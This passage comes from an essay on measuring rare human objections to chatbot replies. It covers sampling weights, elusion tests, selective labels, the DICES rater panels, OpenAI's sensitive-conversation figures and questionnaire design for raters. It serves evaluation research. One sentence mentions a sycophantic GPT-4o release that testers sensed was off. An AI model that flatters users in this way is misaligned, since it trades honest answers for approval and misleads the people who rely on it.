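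Experts can nominate replies from the pool. The researcher should put these in a separate group and rate them all, giving each a weight of 1 so that it represents only itself. Experts can also write difficult test cases, but these don't belong to the pool and have no weight. Such cases can show that a simulator misses a certain kind of objection, but not how often it does so in use.

Ratings from other models are the easiest signal to obtain because the models can score the whole pool. However, they may have the same blind spots as the simulator, just as the judges of programming feedback shared blind spots with one another.

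Suppose the signal is a model so similar to the simulator that the 1,000 replies it flags include only 15 of the 80 misses. The researcher rates 500 of them, finds 7 or 8 vetoes, and correctly estimates that the group contains about 15. The other 65 misses are among the 8,930 unflagged replies. If the researcher rates 300 of those, there is about a one in nine chance of finding no misses. The estimated hit rate would then be 20 in 35, or 57 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent.

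It is safer to combine signals with different weaknesses, for instance by flagging a reply if it draws a complaint, touches on a listed subject or fails another model's check. But no combination can guarantee that the unflagged replies contain nothing objectionable.

### The replies that nothing flagged

The better signal flags 60 of the 80 misses, leaving 20 among the 8,930 unflagged replies. A sample of 300 of these replies has about an even chance of containing none of the 20. If it contains none, the veto rate among the unflagged replies could still be as high as 1 percent by the rule of three. That would allow about 89 misses, more than the simulator's actual total of 80.

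If the researcher ignores this possibility, the estimated hit rate is 20 in 80, or 25 percent. The usual standard error formula also understates the uncertainty, because it estimates the variance within each group from the sample, and a group with no vetoes in its sample appears to have zero variance. The 95 percent interval runs from about 21 to 31 percent and excludes the true rate of 20 percent. If the researcher allows for 89 more misses, the hit rate could be as low as 20 in 169, or 12 percent.

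Ratings of unflagged replies are useful even though almost none are vetoes, because they determine how low the hit rate might be. To show that the unflagged replies contain no more than 20 misses, the researcher would need about 1,340 ratings of them with no vetoes.

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search a large collection for documents relevant to a court case. Software often sorts the documents first, and the lawyers set aside those it classifies as irrelevant. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the set-aside documents and calculate the share that is relevant, called the elusion rate. The 9,930 replies that the simulator passed are like the set-aside documents, and its elusion rate is 80 in 9,930, or 0.8 percent.

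This sounds reassuring until one compares it with the base rate of 1 percent. The two are related by

share of vetoes missed = elusion rate × share of replies passed / base rate

which here comes to 0.0081 × 0.993 / 0.01, or 80 percent. An elusion rate of 0.8 percent would be an excellent result if people vetoed 20 percent of all replies, because the simulator would then be missing only about 3 or 4 percent of the vetoes. An elusion test can also find nothing by luck. About 9 percent of samples of 300 passed replies would contain none of the simulator's misses.

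An upper limit is a cautious bound, so using it as an estimate in further calculations can mislead. Suppose the researcher divides the unflagged replies into ten equal groups, rates 30 in each, and finds no vetoes. The rule of three gives each group an upper limit of 10 percent, or about 89 misses, and the ten limits add up to 893. Treating the same 300 ratings as one sample gives an upper limit of 89 misses across all the groups. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits from the rule of three compounds their pessimism in this way.

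*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian estimate instead. The researcher states how likely different veto rates are before seeing the ratings (the prior), then uses the ratings to revise this. The prior should draw on real information, because priors meant to assume nothing can give different estimates. After 300 ratings without a veto, two common priors of this kind disagree: the uniform prior implies about 30 misses among the unflagged replies, and the Jeffreys prior implies about 15.

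### When people see only what a filter flagged

Many companies already have thousands of human ratings from ordinary operation, but often only of items that a filter sent for review. Statisticians call these selective labels. If reviewers see only the 70 replies that the simulator vetoed, and confirm 20 of those vetoes, the company learns that the simulator's precision is 29 percent. It doesn't learn how many vetoes the simulator missed, because reviewers never saw the replies it passed. Collecting more ratings in the same way would make the precision estimate more exact but still wouldn't show the misses.

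Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, gives a simple example of what can't be determined from such records. Suppose only a quarter of cases have labels, and half of those labels are 0 and half are 1. A model that always predicts 0 and a model that always predicts 1 are equally accurate on the labeled cases. If every hidden label is 0, the first model is wrong in 12.5 percent of all cases and the second in 87.5 percent. If every hidden label is 1, these figures are reversed.

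Mansouri's remedy is to assume a limit on how much hidden cases can differ from recorded ones that look the same. The limit, called gamma, is the largest allowed ratio between the odds of an outcome in the two groups. If gamma is 2 and half of the recorded cases have the outcome, between one third and two thirds of the similar hidden cases have it. Mansouri then calculates the range of possible values for a model's tail risk, its average loss over its worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent.

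In simulations with gamma set at 2 and losses on a scale from 0 to 1, increasing the records from 1,000 to 100,000 narrowed this range from 0.614 to 0.147. Even unlimited records would have left a range of 0.095. Narrowing it further requires obtaining hidden labels.

Mansouri tested how to choose which outcomes to obtain, using LendingClub loans with known repayments and hiding a little over half of the outcomes. One method recovered the outcomes that would narrow the range most, and another recovered outcomes at random. With about 16 percent of the hidden outcomes, the targeted method removed a median of 61 percent of the ambiguity, and the random method removed 16 percent. The calculation depends on the choice of gamma, whose true value in these tests was 3. When Mansouri set gamma below 2, the unadjusted ranges never contained the true risk.

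The method also requires every kind of case to have some chance of being recorded, but a filter with a fixed cut-off excludes some kinds entirely. Mansouri had the same problem with LendingClub's past applications. Of 390,644 applications, 180,903 had credit scores below the lender's minimum, and none of those led to a loan. Estimates for those applicants had to be extrapolated from people who received loans.

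A company can avoid this gap by also sending reviewers a small random share of the replies that pass its filter. In the running example, a 1 percent share adds about 99 ratings per batch of 10,000 replies. On average, reviewers would find fewer than one miss in a single batch, but about eight across ten batches. The company can then estimate how many vetoes its filter misses without guessing gamma.

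### Rare conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports the company's first estimates of how often users show signs of serious distress. The estimated rates are far below 1 percent.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
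| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users that spring, and 0.07 percent of them would be 350,000 people. But a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about one with signs of psychosis or mania, and ChatGPT might well have answered it properly.

OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations it chose because they were likely to produce bad replies, with more than 1,000 for each of the three areas. Automated graders judged that the updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour in 92 percent of the mental health conversations, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. Compliance rose from 77 to 91 percent for suicide and self-harm, and from 50 to 97 percent for emotional reliance.

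These conversations are an enriched sample without published sampling weights, so readers can compare the two versions but can't work out how often either fails in ordinary use. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent average traffic. Kinds of failure that nobody thought to select for would not appear in the test.

OpenAI estimates that the update reduced non-compliant replies in actual traffic by 65 percent in the first two areas and by about 80 percent in the third. These estimates rely on a system that finds the relevant conversations, and OpenAI notes that the system can't find a useful share of them without also flagging some irrelevant ones. If 1 message in 10,000 is relevant, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent flags about ten irrelevant messages for every relevant one.

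The announcement doesn't report what share of relevant conversations the detector catches, and it mentions no random check of the conversations the detector didn't flag. If the detector misses half of the relevant conversations, the true rates could be about twice what the confirmed cases suggest. The estimated reductions are less sensitive to this, because the detector would miss conversations both before and after the update. They would still be too large if the update helped mainly in conversations the detector can catch.

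Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 replies from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, depending on the area. But they agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so one clinician's verdict may not settle whether a reply was a failure, even in a conversation that everyone recognises as serious.

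## Recruiting enough raters and telling dissent from noise

Even a well-chosen item will look harmless if nobody on the human panel objects to it. Suppose a reply's objection probability is q, and the researcher draws k raters at random. Each rater has a chance of 1 − q of accepting the reply, so the chance that all k accept it is (1 − q)^k, and

chance of at least one objection = 1 − (1 − q)^k

| Objection probability | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters | 112 raters | 300 raters |
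|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 67.6% | 95.1% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 39.7% | 89.6% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 41.0% | 92.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If 2 percent of people would object, a study needs 149 raters for a 95 percent chance of recruiting at least one of them. If the fraction who would object is q, it needs about 3/q raters, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

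*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per item. Suppose a test has 100 replies, each rated by five new people, and each rater has a 2 percent chance of objecting to any reply. On average, about 90 replies will draw no objections. Nearly all of the other 10 will draw one objection from five raters, or 20 percent, which is ten times the true rate. A simulator that correctly predicted 2 percent for every reply would match the human figure on none of them, while one that never objected would match it on about 90. A majority vote would hide nearly all the objections that do appear, because at least three of the five raters would object to the same reply only about once in 13,000 replies.

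A panel of 112 will usually include an objector, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many people object. If 2 of the 112 object, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of objecting runs from about 0.2 to 6.3 percent.

### The DICES ratings

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is one of the few public datasets with panels this large. In its conversations, people followed researchers' instructions to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Other people then rated the chatbot's last reply in each conversation.

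In the United States, 123 raters each rated all 350 conversations in DICES-350. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of these raters for poor work, leaving 104, while a later study with a different rule removed 11, leaving 112. DICES-990, the other part of the dataset, has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, each of whom rated only some of the conversations. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people's answers, includes DICES-990, with an average of 72 responses per question. That gives a 77 percent chance of hearing from at least one member of a 2 percent minority.

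Aroyo and colleagues published every rating instead of one verdict per conversation. They argue that views of safety depend on people's social and cultural background, so a single label would hide real differences. With all the ratings, other researchers can also apply their own decision rule, or draw panels of three or five raters to see how much the results vary.

Objections are common in DICES-350, as expected with provoked conversations. Raters answered 16 questions about possible harms, and Aroyo and colleagues counted a rating as unsafe if the rater said yes to any of them. By that definition, 33 percent of ratings were unsafe. Particular reasons for objecting can be much rarer. In one conversation, a user keeps asking the chatbot why it is a Republican, and it answers that it isn't qualified to say. Of 112 raters, 9 found this reply unsafe, and only one objected because it was polarising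 or endorsed something. In another, the chatbot asks what the Holocaust is. About 51 raters found that unsafe, but only 3 called it misinformation.

### GPT-4 and 112 raters

In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared five language models with the DICES-350 raters. GPT-4 did best when the prompt asked for a short analysis before the rating. Its safe-or-unsafe verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the share of raters who found each reply unsafe. The median rater's correlation was 0.51, and the average of three randomly chosen raters reached 0.72.

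GPT-4 therefore tracked the panel better than a typical rater did, yet it passed 27 replies that more than half of the panel considered unsafe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter, which the raters generally didn't want a chatbot to do. A correlation of 0.59 is even less informative about objections from one or two raters than about these majority objections.

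Movva and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than with others. They compared its correlation with each of ten race-and-gender groups to its correlations with random groups of the same size. All ten fell within the range expected by chance, but the ranges were wide. For Latinx women, the range was 0.44 to 0.64. The dataset was therefore too small to show whether GPT-4 served some groups worse than others. GPT-4 also failed to predict which of two racial groups would find a given conversation less safe.

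A newer way to look for such differences is to run Omar and colleagues' replacement test within each group, but the results are hard to compare between groups. The test permits a smaller loss of agreement in groups whose members agree more with one another, so a model faces a stricter standard in those groups. In DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues found the highest inter-rater reliability among Latinx raters, so the standard would probably be strictest for them.

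### More items or more raters

A researcher with a fixed budget can have a few raters judge many items or many raters judge a few items. Suppose the researcher can afford 1,000 ratings and every item has an objection probability of 2 percent. The expected number of objections is 20 under either plan, but they are spread differently across the items. With 200 items and five raters each, about 19 items receive an objection, and usually at most one receives more than one. With 10 items and 100 raters each, about six items receive two or more objections, so the researcher can begin to see how many people object to each.

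The second design is much worse if objectionable items are rare. If only 1 item in 100 draws objections, a random set of 10 has about a one in ten chance of including one. A researcher who expects both kinds of rarity should first build an enriched sample, then use a large panel for each item in it. Aroyo and colleagues report a median of two minutes per conversation, so 200 conversations with 149 raters each would take almost 1,000 hours of rating.

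Studies of ratings per item generally favour larger panels than researchers now use. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated human ratings based on real datasets, along with two models. One model drew its ratings from the same distribution as the people, and the other did the same with added disturbance. They then measured how many ratings were needed to show that the first model was better. For many common metrics, 5 to 10 ratings per item were not enough. With 1,000 items, detecting the difference in mean error took at least 25 raters per item, and for a fixed budget, using up to 100 per item could be worthwhile.

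These simulations treated each rating as unrelated to the others, but a strict rater tends to be strict about many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by repeatedly drawing raters from real datasets and keeping each rater's answers together across items. They also randomly altered between 10 and 40 percent of one model's ratings to make that model worse than the other.

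When the researchers kept each rater's answers together, the best number of raters per item on DICES-350 rose from 40 to 100, with 30 percent of the ratings altered, though 1,000 ratings were still enough to detect the difference in mean error. On the Stanford toxicity comments, where the same raters had judged batches of 20, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

These figures do not show how many raters are needed to capture rare objections. Four of Pandita and colleagues' metrics (accuracy, precision, recall and F1) first reduce each item to its most common answer. If 98 of 100 raters accept a reply, the most common answer is "accept" whether or not a simulator reproduces the two objections. Recall in their study therefore does not measure the share of individual objections that a simulator reproduces.

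Their other metrics, and those of Homan and colleagues, compare average ratings or the shares of each answer. These metrics can register the loss of a 2 percent objection, but they combine it with every other difference and then average or count over items. A simulator that lost such an objection on every item would change only 2 percent of the ratings, a fifth of the smallest disturbance that Pandita and colleagues tested. For mean error on DICES-350, their best use of 1,000 ratings was 10 conversations with 100 raters each. That may be sensible for comparing two models overall, but 10 conversations are far too few to look for a problem that occurs in 1 conversation in 100.

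### When an objection is only a slip

Larger panels also produce more mistakes. A rater may click the wrong button, misread a reply or stop paying attention. Rating all 350 DICES conversations at the median pace takes nearly 12 hours, so some lapses are inevitable. If 1 percent of ratings are careless objections, 112 raters will produce at least one on 67.6 percent of the items that nobody actually objects to. The one rater who marked the Republican conversation as polarising may therefore have done so by mistake.

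Suppose 112 raters each judge 1,000 replies and object by mistake 1 percent of the time. Each rater has a 2 percent chance of sincerely objecting to each of ten replies, and nobody sincerely objects to the rest. The panel will produce about 22 sincere objections and 1,120 mistaken ones. A simulator that reproduced every sincere objection and none of the mistaken ones would have a measured hit rate of only about 2 percent of all recorded objections.

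Requiring several objections before counting an item as contested only partly separates dissent from noise. With a minimum of three, about 102 of the 990 harmless replies would still count as contested because of slips alone, and 3 or 4 of the 10 genuinely contested ones would be missed. A minimum also discards a correct objection raised by only one rater, such as the only one who recognises a dangerous dose.

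Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet reliably separate sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design or unclear items. Researchers can try several methods, but each can discard real objections.

### Asking again and asking why

The simplest check is to show objectors the same reply again some days later, mixed with other replies so that they don't know they are being checked. If slips are independent, only 1 percent of the careless objectors will slip again, which in the example would reduce 1,120 careless objections to about 11. If sincere objectors repeat their objection four times in five, about 18 of the 22 would remain. Sincere objections would then rise from 2 percent of all objections to about 60 percent. The check would add about 1,140 ratings to the original 112,000.

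Asking raters again wrongly discards an objection if the rater noticed a real fault the first time but overlooked it the second, or had become used to that kind of joke. It also fails to remove consistent mistakes, since someone who misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again. Asking only the objectors again can't show how many people carelessly accepted a reply, but repeating a random share of the acceptances too would give an estimate.

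Written reasons can expose a consistent misunderstanding, such as when a rater complains about the user's words and so has judged the wrong part of the conversation. They can also show that an objection was deliberate, such as when a rater explains that aspartame is dangerous for people with phenylketonuria. However, a researcher who keeps only well-explained objections will lose those from people who write poorly or can't yet say what bothers them. OpenAI's testers, for example, had only a feeling that the sycophantic GPT-4o was slightly off. It is therefore better to treat a good reason as grounds for keeping an objection than to require one before counting it.

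### Checks on the rater

Researchers can also assess each rater instead of each rating. They can include attention checks, which are questions with obvious answers, and look for implausibly fast work or identical answers throughout. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters based on speed, repeated answers, and other signs. These checks matter because one person who marks everything unsafe would add an objection to all 350 conversations.

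The same checks can exclude someone who reads quickly, or who sincerely thinks a chatbot shouldn't discuss any of these subjects. Movva and colleagues' rule is riskier because it treats disagreement as a sign of poor work. They removed the 11 raters who disagreed with the majority more than 80 percent of the time. The rule would not affect someone who disagrees only occasionally, but it could remove someone who objects to a whole kind of reply if most of the test is made up of such replies.

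The two teams started with the same 123 people and kept 104 and 112 of them. The difference of eight is about 7 percent of the larger panel, more than three times the share of objectors in the 2 percent case. The choice of exclusion rule can therefore determine whether a rare objection appears in the data, even when it hardly affects an average.

### Modelling subgroups and spam

NUTMEG (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) is a statistical model for removing careless ratings while keeping disagreements between groups. Older models of this kind assume that each item has one true label and treat departures from it as errors, whereas NUTMEG assumes one true label per item for each group. In the model, a rater either gives their group's label on an item or "spams", which means answering from a personal habit unrelated to the item. NUTMEG estimates the groups' labels and each rater's tendency to spam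 at the same time, by finding the values that best fit all the ratings.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with known true answers. They created 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five ratings each. NUTMEG's estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model without groups. NUTMEG also recovered the minority's opinions much better when they differed from the majority's.

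Small groups need far more ratings per item. When the minority made up 30 percent of raters, five ratings per item gave 92 percent accuracy in estimating its opinions. When it made up 10 percent, even 15 ratings per item were not enough to match that. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between groups when such disagreement was rare, because a few stray ratings could look like a real difference.

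NUTMEG's assumption that each group has a single true label is the main problem for rare objections. If 2 people in 100 find a joke about illness intolerable, and they belong to different age and ethnic groups, nearly everyone in each group accepts the joke, so NUTMEG will label it "acceptable" for every group and treat the two objections as spam. It may also rate those two people as unreliable if they object to every such joke.

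The model can keep their objections if the researcher defines a group by what they share, such as recent bereavement, and recruits enough of its members. But the researcher has to know about the group first. The approach may also help little on real data. Ivey and colleagues found that models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted judgments of politeness better than models trained on other labels, but did not predict judgments of offensiveness significantly better.

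### Expert review

An expert can settle whether a rater was right about a dangerous dose, but has much less authority over whether a joke is hurtful. On DICES-350, trust and safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 percent of conversations. The experts labelled the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe in 30 percent, and the reverse happened in 4 percent. Expert review would therefore add many objections to this dataset, but would also overrule some that most raters shared.

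Experts disagree with one another too. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) covers 10,461 comparisons between pairs of chatbot replies, each judged by two experts and two crowd workers. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1 percent of the time. In 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other, but the two groups preferred opposite replies in 9.2 percent of these. Six models ranked in the same order whether experts or crowd workers supplied the labels, so the disagreement did not show in the ranking.

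Jha is an independent researcher working alone, and choosing the better of two similar replies is harder to agree on than rejecting a dangerous one. Still, if only one expert reviews each objection, whether it is kept may depend on which expert reviews it. A cautious researcher can have two or more experts review each objection and keep it if any of them supports it.

Discarded ratings are also worth keeping, along with the reasons for discarding them, so that others can repeat the analysis under a different rule. Jha had to leave out HelpSteer2, another dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, because it contained only combined scores.

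### Recruiting more of the people affected

A researcher who knows which people are likely to object can recruit more of them than a random sample would include. Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's users are recently bereaved, and 30 percent of them would object to a joke about illness, compared with 0.5 percent of everyone else. About 2 percent of all users would then object. A random panel of 112 would include five or six bereaved people, of whom probably one or two would object. If half the panel were bereaved, about 17 people would object.

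This also makes slips much less of a problem. At a slip rate of 1 percent, 56 people produce fewer than one careless objection on average, so carelessness would not explain 17 objections.

The raw share of objectors in this panel would be about 15 percent, nearly eight times too high. To estimate the share among all users, the researcher has to give each group its true weight:

estimated share = 0.05 × (share of bereaved raters who object) + 0.95 × (share of other raters who object)

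This again gives about 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 for a random panel of the same size. The improvement is modest because the other 56 raters now represent 95 percent of users. One careless objection among them adds 1.7 points to the estimate, nearly doubling it, while one among the bereaved adds only 0.09 points. Objections from raters outside the affected group are therefore especially important to check.

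Reweighting corrects for the number of people in each group, but not for which of them volunteer. If the researcher recruits through a bereavement charity, the volunteers may be more easily hurt by such jokes than other bereaved people, or more used to discussing death.

Aroyo and colleagues oversampled some groups in DICES-350, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, or about ten people in each. Samples of ten are useful for studying common differences between groups, but each has only an 18 percent chance of including anyone who shares an objection held by 2 percent of people. Because the panel was balanced this way, its unweighted totals don't represent the American public.

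### What demographic labels leave out

Age, sex and ethnicity are easy to record, but they may have little to do with a rater's objection. Movva and colleagues measured the correlation between each rater's verdicts and GPT-4's. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across the whole panel and between 0.075 and 0.132 within the race-and-gender groups, so a rater's group was often a poor guide to how well GPT-4 matched that person. They suggest recording other facts, such as past experience of online harm.

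A panel could match the population perfectly on age, sex and ethnicity and still include no one who would notice the danger in the diet drink. Researchers can use screening questions to find such people, but only if they have already thought of the condition or experience to ask about.

When they haven't, a researcher can ask people who repeat an objection what led them to make it, then recruit others with the same experience. If many of them object as well, the first objection was probably not a slip. The second sample has to consist of new people because any small set of objectors will have something in common by chance.

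## Asking for objections without creating them

A panel can include people who would object to a reply and still record no objection, because nobody asked them for one. Suppose a dietitian rates the reply that recommends a diet drink with aspartame. She finds it clear and friendly, remembers the danger to people with phenylketonuria, and gives it 3 out of 5. A researcher who sees only the 3 can't tell her safety concern from another rater's complaint about the tone.

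In targeted elicitation, the researcher asks directly whether anything should block an item, whom it could harm and how severely, instead of waiting for a low overall score. But a pointed question can lead raters to report problems they would not otherwise have noticed or minded. The table lists three ways to ask about the diet drink.

| Question | If the rater objects | If the rater doesn't object |
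|---|---|---|
| Overall: "How good is this reply, from 1 to 5?" | A low score shows dislike, but neither the reason nor whether she would block the reply. | A high score may hide an objection that other merits outweighed. |
| Open: "Should anything stop the chatbot from giving this reply? If so, what is it, whom could it harm, and how severely?" | She noticed the problem unaided and would block the reply. | She may have found nothing, overlooked the problem, or thought it too minor to mention. |
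| Direct: "Could this reply harm someone with a medical condition? If so, how severely?" | She accepts that the harm is possible once somebody suggests it. She might not have noticed it alone, and she might not block the reply. | She considered this kind of harm and, as far as she knows, there is none. |

### What patients leave out

Medical researchers have compared open and direct questions for decades, because a patient in a drug trial is often the only person who knows about a symptom. Allen, Chandler and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials*, reviewed 33 studies, most of which compared an open question, such as how the patient has been feeling, with a checklist of symptoms. In one study, researchers randomly divided 214 patients with enlarged prostates into three groups. Two groups answered differently worded open questions, and 14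 and 13 percent of patients reported at least one adverse event (a medical problem that the drug may or may not have caused), for totals of 11 and 14 events. The third group received a checklist, and 77 percent of patients reported at least one adverse event, for a total of 238.

Other studies found smaller gaps. When researchers gave the two kinds of question to separate groups, the share of people reporting at least one event was 12 to 64 percentage points higher with a checklist. (The review calls these figures risk ratios, but its own counts show that they are differences.)

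The additional reports may not be useful. In a 1975 study of employees who were not in a drug trial, 89 percent marked at least one symptom on a checklist, while 41 and 36 percent wrote one down on two kinds of blank form. Most of these symptoms were probably real, but no trial drug had caused them. Likewise, a rater given a list of twenty possible harms may find one that almost any reply could conceivably cause. None of the 33 studies had a fully reliable record of what patients experienced, so we don't know how many of the additional reports were mistaken.

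Some evidence suggests that the problems people volunteer are more serious than those a checklist adds, but an open question alone can miss many that matter. Ten studies asked the same people both ways and examined what kind of events they reported. In six of them, the open question tended to bring out the more severe or bothersome events. In a study of children's treatment, clinicians acted on 31 percent of the events that came up in answer to an open question, but on only 12 to 15 percent of those that came up through more detailed questions. However, 19 of the 37 clinically relevant events emerged only when the clinicians went through the body system by system, so the open question alone would have missed at least half of them.

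Some of the missing events were severe. In one study, 31 people (7.5 percent) rated a symptom as severe on a checklist after leaving it out of their answer to an open question. In another, 36 percent of the patients who told an interviewer about sexual problems caused by their drug had not reported them on an earlier checklist, even though the problems worried them.

When Allen and colleagues interviewed trial participants, some said they had forgotten a symptom, thought it irrelevant, or feared what would happen if they reported it. Raters could stay silent for similar reasons, especially if they suspect that the company drops people who object too often. A longer checklist helps only with forgetting. *How experiences become data*, a study of malaria and HIV drug trials, concludes that no practical checklist could prompt everything that people forget or dismiss, and one checklist in the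 review already had 252 items.

The wording of an open question matters too. In *Working towards consensus on methods used to elicit participant-reported safety data*, a panel of experts on malaria trials preferred to ask patients about any change or new complaint since the last visit. They advised against asking about side effects of the drug, because patients would first have to decide what caused the symptom. For the same reason, "Should anything stop the chatbot from giving this reply?" is a better opening than "Does this reply violate the safety policy?", which requires the rater to fit her objection to the policy's categories before mentioning it.

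### Ticking boxes and answering yes or no

Raters who receive a list of possible harms can either tick those that apply or answer yes or no to each one. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, randomly gave students at Washington State University one format or the other. In 16 comparisons, 15 of them online, students marked an average of 4.1 options on check-all lists and 5.0 on yes/no lists. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 16. For a list of 12 descriptions of the campus, the average was 4.4 with the check-all format and 6.6 with yes/no.

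The students spent about two and a half times as long on the yes/no lists, and Smyth and colleagues argue that they considered each option more carefully. But some of the extra time went into clicking "no". The researchers got better evidence by also presenting some lists in reverse order. In 8 of 10 questions, students who answered check-all lists quickly chose options more often when those options were near the top than when they were near the bottom, so many of these students probably didn't read to the end.

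The yes/no format could also inflate the count if undecided people say yes to be agreeable. Smyth and colleagues tested this on two questions by adding "don't know" or "neutral" as a third option. The third option didn't draw answers away from "yes", which is reassuring, but the questions were about the campus and college sports. Raters who think a researcher is looking for harmful replies might be more inclined to say yes to be agreeable.

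Later results vary. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* lists gaps of 3.1, 7.3 and 24 percent from studies that asked a series of yes/no questions, but its own test of a yes/no grid found a gap of only 0.05 percent. Pew Research Center's policy is now to prefer yes/no questions. For rare objections, the strongest reason to use them is that an unchecked box is ambiguous. The rater may think the harm doesn't apply, be undecided, or have skipped the line, and only the first is an acceptance that a researcher can test a simulator against.

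### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Raters often report harms that they don't expect to suffer themselves. In Wang, Díaz and colleagues' *Just a strange pic* (2025), 637 people each rated about 50 AI-generated images on how harmful they found them and how harmful they thought others would find them. On average, they gave higher ratings for others.

Raters who say how others would react are making a prediction, as a simulated rater does. If 30 raters don't mind a joke about illness but say that other people would, the researcher has 30 predictions and no objections. The dietitian's warning is different because she knows that some people can't safely drink aspartame, even though she can. A researcher can separate these cases by asking raters whether they object themselves, whom the reply could harm, and how they know.

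Wang and colleagues also let people comment on each image. Many comments described reactions that the available categories (biased, sexual or violent) did not cover, such as fear or disgust at distorted faces. Fear came up 233 times, and images that raters had labelled "not harmful" accounted for the second-largest share of these mentions. But people commented on only 16.8 percent of the images they rated. A third of them never commented, while 90 people commented more than 20 times each. It is better to require an answer, even if it is only "nothing", because when raters can skip the question, a missing comment could mean either that they had no objection or that they chose not to answer.

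### When both answers seem reasonable

A rater choosing between "block" and "pass" may find both defensible. For example, a joke about illness may be fine between friends but not in reply to a patient, and the conversation may not show which situation applies. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from disagreement between raters because a single rater finds more than one answer reasonable. It also differs from a careless objection because the rater has understood the reply.

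Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for a response set, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable. Suppose 100 people judge the joke. Two would accept only "block", 88 only "pass", and 10 either. If those 10 all choose "pass" when they have to pick one, the recorded objection rate is 2 percent. Now suppose a simulated panel has the same response sets, but the 10 members who accept either answer split evenly. The rate is then 7 percent. A researcher who compares the forced choices will conclude that the simulator produces more than three times as many objections as it should, although the two panels differ only in how they break ties.

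Let y be the share of raters who choose "block", and let β be the share of the other raters who would also have found "block" reasonable. Then

share who find blocking reasonable = y + β × (1 − y)

In the human panel, y is 0.02 and β is 10 in 98, or about 0.10, so forced choice raises the objection rate from 2 to 12 percent. The same β would raise an objection held by half the panel only from 50 to 55 percent. Forced choice can therefore distort rare objections most. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the response sets from forced choices alone unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable.

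To see how much this matters when choosing a judge, they compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model rated every item ten times with a forced-choice prompt and ten times with a response-set prompt. The models broke ties very differently. When they judged whether summaries were fluent, for example, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

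On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came seventh out of eight. When Guerdan and colleagues instead used response sets to decide which comments a moderator should suppress, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30 percent less consistent with the human ones. But on one task about whether a sentence follows from another, the same judge came first on both a forced-choice measure and one based on response sets.

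The datasets in this experiment contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues calculated what the human response sets would have been under a range of assumed values for β, based on the models' values. Their results show that the ranking can change this much if people break ties in certain ways, but not that people actually break ties in those ways. The models are also old, though newer ones could still break ties differently from people.

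When a company already has forced-choice ratings, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both forced-choice answers and response sets for a small subset, then using it to estimate the response sets for the rest. In their simulations, 100 paired ratings were nearly as good as complete response sets. This is risky for rare objections because it applies one β to a whole task. If β is 0.10 on average, the method will estimate that about a tenth of raters could defend blocking each reply, even a recipe, and so create objections to thousands of harmless replies.

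Their simplest recommendation suits a veto study better. The researcher adds a third option, such as "could go either way", and tells raters when to use it. Human and simulated raters can then both mark cases as uncertain, and the team can decide afterwards whether an uncertain answer should count as a veto. A moderator might ignore an uncertain answer about a joke but act on one about a dose of medicine.

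### How an enriched sample changes the raters

The mix of items can also change how people judge. In the 870-reply enriched sample described earlier, people would veto about 6 percent of the replies, compared with 1 percent in the full pool. Sampling weights correct for how the researcher selected the replies, but not for any effect the selection has on the people reading them.

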